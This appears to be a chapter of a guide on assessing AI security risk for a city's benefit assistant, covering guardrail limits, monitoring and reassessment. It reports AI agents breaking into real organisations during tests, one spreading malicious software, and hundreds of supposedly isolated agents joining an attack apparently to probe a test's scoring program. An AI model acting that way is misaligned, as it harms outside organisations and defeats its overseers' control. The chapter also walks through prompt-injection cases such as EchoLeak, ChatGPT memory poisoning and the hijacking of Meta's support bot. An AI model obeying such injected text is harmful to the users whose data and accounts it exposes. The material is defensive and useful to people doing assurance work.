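In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop an AI system from doing something forbidden. Apostol Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, had published the proof in May in IEEE Security & Privacy as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026).

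In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) starts from an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its operator has a policy on which prompts to block. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. Vassilev then imagines a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. His theorem is that for every checker there is some true statement, related to the blocked prompts, that it will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

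1. Choose a large number n and take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n".
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
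4. This program is short. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program stays the same length, so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output a prompt that no such program can output. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker never accepts the statement for any of the prompts of which it is true.

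The unprovable truth concerns how long a program has to be to output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would catch it. Vassilev draws every prompt in the argument from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem would hold even for a filter that rejects all messages, though no harmful prompt could get past such a filter. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but that step needs a further argument that he does not give in the preprint.

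Vassilev also offers a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one of its two cases, short programs can output every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false, so the checker misses no truth by not accepting it. In principle, a long enough list could sort every prompt in a finite set correctly. Vassilev's practical point is stronger. Today's models accept so much text that nobody could ever test all the possible prompts.

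*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains an impossibility result about guardrails that decide whether an agent may run a given program. If "dangerous" depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and only the dangerous ones. But a guardrail may still block them all if its owner accepts that it will block some harmless programs too. The city makes a similar trade when its payment system refuses every new bank account until a caseworker has phoned the claimant, which delays honest claimants by a few days so that criminals can't get through at once.

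The test results give good reason to think that Vassilev's conclusion is nevertheless right. If it is, it rules out any claim that a system resists all adversarial prompts. But the city could not learn from it how hard the successful prompts are to find or how much damage they could do.

NIST draws three recommendations from the proof: red teams should search constantly for new attacks, developers should keep updating their guardrails in response, and operators should limit the impact of a successful attack and recover quickly. The advice is sensible, but the first two recommendations don't follow from the theorem. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so the theorem still applies to it. In the preprint, Vassilev writes only that updating the policy "may be effective".

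The better argument for constant searching is the economic one Vassilev makes in NIST's announcement, that defenders can aim to make each new attack cost more to find than attackers can afford. AISI's figures partly support this, since its testers needed much longer against newer models. The proof more directly supports limiting the impact of attacks, because an organisation that can't rule out a successful attack should plan for one.

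Constant monitoring also needs tools and people that many organisations lack. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists obstacles that NIST's researchers identified, including logs scattered across systems, no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools and too few qualified specialists.

### Limiting the damage or hardening the model

If the city can't rule out that text in a payslip could let an attacker take control of its assistant, it can limit what the attacker would gain. It can also require a model that is harder for attackers to control, and accept a modest claim about how much harder.

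The UK's National Cyber Security Centre emphasises limiting the damage from prompt injection most. David C, its technical director for platforms research, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that somebody types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. Language models don't allow this separation, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated", and David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop it.

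He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He also recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. While reading a claimant's payslip, the assistant could see her file and add a document to it but couldn't approve a payment. Operators should also log failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

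Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what an agent does. Attacks that beat the most resistant model in their competition worked on the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, so switching models offers limited protection.

Restricting the assistant makes it less useful. The city bought it partly to approve payments, and if a caseworker has to approve them instead, it will save her less time. Restrictions also can't prevent every kind of harm. A doctored payslip might make the assistant describe a false claim as genuine, and a busy caseworker might then approve it, even though the assistant never exceeded its permissions. An agent that has gone wrong can also be hard to contain. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that isolating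 one computer may not be enough when an agent can reach several connected services. The city would need to be able to cancel the assistant's access keys quickly.

The model's own resistance still matters. In the 2026 competition results, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. Outside testing can also lead to improvements. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reports that such findings led to fixes. Nasr and colleagues consider even the filters they defeated worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

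Some researchers have tried to replace tests with certified robustness, a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter presented the best-known method for large image classifiers in "Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019). They certified a correct answer for 49 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against any change up to a certain size. Unlike a clean test result, this guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. But the permitted change is so small that turning a single black pixel white would exceed it, and forging a line of a payslip would exceed it by far more. No comparable guarantee exists for a general-purpose language model that reads whatever strangers send it.

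Buyers should also check what a proof assumes. One of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked comes from a paper with "provable defense" in its title. Their automated search beat it 76 per cent of the time without information about how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time with that information.

### A claim about the rent that tests can support

The city's assurance case included 200 test approvals that named the wrong account, and the payment system refused them all. The system applies a fixed rule to an account number, so an engineer can read the rule, check that nothing bypasses it, and use the 200 approvals to confirm that the live system follows it. If the system behaved like a language model, the 200 refusals would give an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on its failure rate, which is far too high for a service with 150,000 claimants.

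The city can use this difference by testing as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. It gives testers the assistant's own login and lets them send any request to the database and the payment system. The result then doesn't depend on whether the testers can come up with a payslip that fools the model. If they can't redirect the rent with that access, a criminal who controls the assistant through a document shouldn't be able to either.

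The city could then replace its original goal, that nobody can redirect the rent by uploading documents, with two claims:

- "On 1 June, the payment system sent rent only to the account on the claimant's record, and version 3 of the assistant could not change that account or the phone number that we use to confirm changes. Two outside testers who knew the design spent ten days with the assistant's login and could not redirect a payment."
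- "Version 3 followed the hidden instructions in none of 300 documents that we drew at random from a collection of known attacks. We are 95 per cent confident that attacks from that collection succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. We make no claim about new kinds of attack."

The rent depends mainly on the first claim, which would still hold if a new attack defeated the model. The second claim is about how often the assistant is likely to mislead readers of its summaries. Neither claim covers a caseworker who believes a false summary and changes the account without making the phone call. To find out how often that happens, the city would have to include its caseworkers in the test.

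## Does an assessment made before deployment still hold afterwards?

Suppose the city had launched its housing-benefit assistant without the power to approve payments. In March the team signs the HUDERAF's screening form. Because the assistant only summarises claims for caseworkers, the team decides that nobody has much reason to attack it and answers "no" to question 18. The team also plans safeguards and a stress test, which testers carry out in April without finding anything serious. In September, with a backlog of claims building up, the head of benefits asks the IT department to let the assistant approve payments. An engineer spends an afternoon creating a login to the payment system.

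The answer "no" was optimistic in March, because the case files were already worth stealing, and it has been false since September. The April test report is still accurate, but the testers never tried to redirect a payment because the assistant could not make payments at the time. Only the answer to question 19 covers the future. In it, the team promised to keep its safeguards in proportion to the threats throughout the project's life, and the city is now breaking that promise, perhaps without anyone realising.

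The risk index goes out of date too. In March, an assessor could reasonably have judged it unlikely that an attack on the assistant would leave claimants without rent, which scores 1. With 2 for gravity and 1.5 for the number of people affected, the index was 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, a low risk. Once the assistant can approve payments, the same assessor might judge the harm likely, which scores 3 and raises the index to 6.5, a high risk. The city will learn this only if somebody recalculates the index.

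### Changes after launch

Wider permissions are one of several changes that can make an answer false:

| Change | Example for the assistant | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces version 3 with version 4 | The supplier |
| New tool or data source | The assistant starts to read claimants' emails | The IT department |
| Wider permissions | The assistant may approve payments | The IT department and the head of benefits |
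| Newly published attack | Researchers show how to hide instructions in a scanned document | Security researchers, and criminals who read their work |
| More capable attackers | A cheap tool writes forgeries and improves them automatically | Possibly nobody, until the attacks begin |

Most of these people have no particular reason to inform the housing team that signed the form. The last two changes can also happen while the city's own system stays the same, so a rule to reassess whenever the city changes its system would miss them.

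An update can make a system harmful even without an attacker. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States moved its Tessa chatbot to a generative AI system. The chatbot began to give harmful answers about dieting, and the association suspended it. NCSC-IE reports that the cause was too little testing and risk assessment after the update. A system can also become unreliable when it stays the same but conditions around it change. Zillow, an American property website, used a model to price the homes it bought, and in 2021 the market moved so quickly that the model's historical data became a poor guide. Zillow closed the programme and reported losses of around $300 million.

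Public bodies are likely to make many such changes. Of the 12 people who answered NCSC-IE's survey, six planned to expand their use of existing AI tools over the next year and seven planned to pilot new ones, but only three planned to add security controls. NCSC-IE had invited 77 people, so these numbers are weak evidence about the Irish public sector as a whole. Still, if an organisation adds tools faster than controls, its assessment forms will soon no longer describe the systems it runs.

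### Three assistants that attackers or researchers got past

Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have each had to fix a deployed assistant since June 2025. Suppose each company's team had filled in both the 2021 questions and the HUDERIA's item B.4.1 before launch.

The first case is EchoLeak, in which an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private information to an attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it without customers having to act. There was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. The flaw's entry in a public database, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a judgement by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA recorded this judgement three days after the entry was published, so it doesn't rule out exploitation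 discovered later.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several of Microsoft's safeguards in turn, including a filter designed to catch injected prompts. Because it had these safeguards, Microsoft's team could have answered questions 19 and 20 honestly without raising a flag. It would surely have said yes to question 18, because an assistant that reads confidential email is an obvious target. The team would probably have written about data theft under B.4.1, since the Council of Europe gives data breaches as an example. It is much less certain that the team would have thought of the route from a stranger's email to a user's earlier chats.

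The second case involved a new data source. In December 2025 OpenAI finished testing a feature that connects ChatGPT to services such as email and cloud storage. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that researchers at the security company Radware used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT leak data. An attacker could also plant an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, where it would affect later conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Once a user connects an inbox, anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of that user's ChatGPT. A team assessing ChatGPT before it had these connections might reasonably have said that a stranger had no easy way to do this.

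In the third case, criminals attacked real people. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help users recover their accounts. In late May, attackers persuaded it to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora's. *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, quotes a security executive as saying that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The attackers resold valuable short usernames within minutes, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

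| Case | Property lost | Questions 18 to 20 | Item B.4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Confidentiality, in a demonstration | A flag for motive, probably none for safeguards or tests | Data theft, but perhaps not the route |
| ChatGPT with email | Confidentiality and integrity, in a demonstration | The same, provided that the team answers again after adding email | The same, with the same condition |
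| Meta's support assistant | Integrity, and availability for the owners who were locked out | A flag for motive | Probably the motive and the opportunity |

B.4.1 would have been most useful to Meta. A team that has to describe the "opportunities" its system offers might write that the assistant can change the email address on an account, and then wonder who could instruct it to do so. The city's reviewer found almost the same flaw when she noticed that the housing-benefit assistant could change phone numbers. A flag for motive would have been less useful, because Meta already knew that criminals steal accounts. According to The Decoder, the company had promoted its AI as a defence against account takeovers.

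This exercise makes the questions look better than they are. It is easy to see which answer should have revealed the risk once you know how the attack worked, but a team before launch has to pick that answer out of dozens. The three cases also exclude every system that a question would have flagged but nobody attacked. The answer to question 18 is yes for almost any assistant with access to private data, so flagging these three is weak evidence that the question is useful.

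The cases are also unusual because somebody reported them. Researchers look for flaws in famous products and publish what they find, and journalists notice when an account linked to the White House changes hands. If a small council's assistant leaked 50 case files, the council might never find out. All three cases are prompt injections, so they are a poor guide to other kinds of attack. NCSC-IE describes a flaw in Langflow, a popular software package for building AI systems, that left thousands of installations open to attack. A team could miss a flaw like that even after thinking hard about who might want to harm its own system.

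### When the AI system is the intruder

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during another security test. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. AI agents also reportedly entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation in 2026.

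A team looking for malicious outsiders could have missed all of this. Question 18 and B.4.1 concern people who might attack or misuse the AI system, but here the AI systems attacked somebody else. The Council of Europe has other items that come closer:

| HUDERIA item | Its subject | How well it fits an agent that breaks into another system |
|---|---|---|
| B.6.7 | Repurposing, including growth in what a system can do | Partly, but the item mainly concerns people who put the system to a new use |
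| C.5.1 | A high level of automation, and people relying on it too much | Partly, but the item concerns the system's dealings with the people it affects |
| C.6.1 | Malfunction, misuse and malicious application | Best of the three, if the team counts the break-in as a malfunction |

A team that reads "breakdown or technical failure" in C.6.1 is more likely to imagine an assistant that crashes or gives a wrong answer than an agent that breaks into another company's computers to complete its task. Such an agent may be working very well, but towards the wrong result. In B.6.6, the Council more usefully suggests "built-in operational constraints" to stop a system from going beyond its intended scope by itself. But B.6.6 applies to systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights, and a team running a cybersecurity test might well think that its agents do neither.

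The closest match in the 2021 form is question 8, on whether someone could repurpose the system for uses on the EU's list of prohibited AI practices. A team that answers yes must set up protections that keep the system to its purpose and show evidence of them in its assurance case. That would be a good requirement for any agent with internet access. But it applies only if the team first thinks of a prohibited use, and the list was not written to cover breaking into a company's servers.

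Timing is also a problem, because items C.5.1 and C.6.1 are in the Council's list for deployment, whereas the Anthropic and Hugging Face break-ins happened during tests. A team that promises a stress test in answer to question 20 avoids a flag, although a badly isolated test can harm outsiders. The assessment may also leave out the people harmed. The city would list its claimants as the people its assistant affects, but would have no reason to list the patients of a hospital whose server an agent might enter.

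The city could cover this gap with a question that applies even without an attacker: "If this system tried to get round an obstacle to its task, what could it reach?" An engineer can check the answer by trying to connect to outside addresses from the machine that runs the assistant. She should do the same from the test environment before each test, because assuming that such an environment is isolated has proved dangerous.

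### Reassessing on time

The Council of Europe's main remedy is "iterative review", in which an organisation plans how it will monitor the system's effects and repeat the assessment during each phase of the system's life, until its retirement. The Council lists changes that may call for a review, including new security vulnerabilities, integration with other systems and serious incidents, and it recommends more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly. Under B.6.7, a team should update or repeat the assessment if the system's function evolves, and payment approval is clearly such a change.

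But the Council leaves the triggers and thresholds to each organisation. The plan for monitoring and reassessment also comes out of the mitigation plan, so a team that stops after triage may never make one. Systems that the team wrongly cleared could then go without reassessment, though they would benefit most from it.

A city can make its own triggers hard to ignore. The owner of the payment system could refuse to issue a login to any AI system without an assessment that mentions payments. The engineer in September would then have had to ask for one. For changes outside the city, permissions could expire after a year unless somebody reviews them. Criminals may start using a new attack before the year is up, so someone also has to follow security news and be able to order a review at once.

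The full study takes 20 working days, and not every change justifies repeating it. If the supplier updated its model every month, a full study each time would take 240 days a year, more than one specialist's working time. The city could instead keep the full study for when the assistant gains new powers or new sources of data. After each monthly update, it could spend half a day checking the assistant's permissions and repeating a fixed set of attacks, which would take six days a year. This short check would show whether a new version is worse against known attacks, but not whether a new kind of attack works.

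Monitoring can catch some of what reassessment misses, but it depends on somebody recognising an attack. NCSC-IE found that few of the organisations it surveyed had any monitoring specific to AI. General alarms also produce many false alarms. If the assistant reads 2,000 documents each working day and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff will get about 20 false alarms a day. With one real attack every 20 working days, they will see about 400 false alarms for each real one, and will probably stop checking. An alarm that goes off only when the assistant requests a file outside the open claim would be much rarer and worth investigating every time.

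Even a well-resourced company can be slow to notice an attack by its own AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

One reason for sharing incident reports is that a city with a system similar to Copilot or Meta's assistant can then ask whether the same thing could happen there. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires organisations that provide essential services to report incidents, but companies often publish only enough to show that an attack is possible, and not which control would have stopped it. Meta declined to give Reuters further details of the Instagram attack. Radware said that OpenAI had fixed the ChatGPT flaw but did not say how.

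An assurance case lets a team find out more precisely what a change affects, provided the team records what each piece of evidence depends on. In March, the city's case might have contained the claim "The assistant cannot approve payments", supported by a list of its permissions. A simple program comparing that list with the live permissions every night would have warned the team, on the evening the engineer created the login, that the claim was false. For a new model version, the team would search for every test result recorded for the old one.

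This only works for things that a computer can compare. A newly published attack doesn't change the permissions or the version number, so a person has to read about it and decide which claims it casts doubt on. Keeping the assurance case up to date also takes time that a city may not have planned for, and an outdated case can mislead more than an outdated form because it looks like proof. The case should carry a date after which nobody may rely on it without a review.

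### What is cheap to change only at the start

It would be a mistake for a city to wait until the system is finished before assessing it, even though earlier answers go out of date so easily. Leslie and colleagues note that recent research on impact assessment gives more weight to assessment beforehand than afterwards, and the Council of Europe's preferred way of dealing with harm, "avoid", means making changes at the outset.

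Some decisions are hard to reverse in practice, even when the technical change is easy. According to The Decoder, Meta removed its assistant's power to change email addresses and reset passwords on the same evening that the account takeovers began, although Reuters reported attacks over the whole weekend. But Meta had introduced the assistant because users who lost their accounts had no human support, and removing those functions didn't provide any. The city could face the same problem. If it stops replacing departing caseworkers because the assistant now approves payments, it can't easily take that power back two years later, when nobody is left to do the work.

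Other decisions become expensive later for more ordinary reasons. Before it signs the contract, the city can ask the supplier to give a month's notice of each new model version and to keep the old one available. After signing, it may have to pay for both. Leaving names and addresses out of the training data takes a few days' work before training, but removing them later may mean retraining the model. If the city didn't log what the assistant did last year, it can't recover that record now, however much it spends.

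Early answers would also stay valid for longer if the team wrote down the assumptions behind them. The team could have written "The assistant reads only uploaded documents and cannot approve payments" next to its "no" to question 18. If the city had kept that line with the assistant's technical settings, the engineer would have seen it in September before he created the login.
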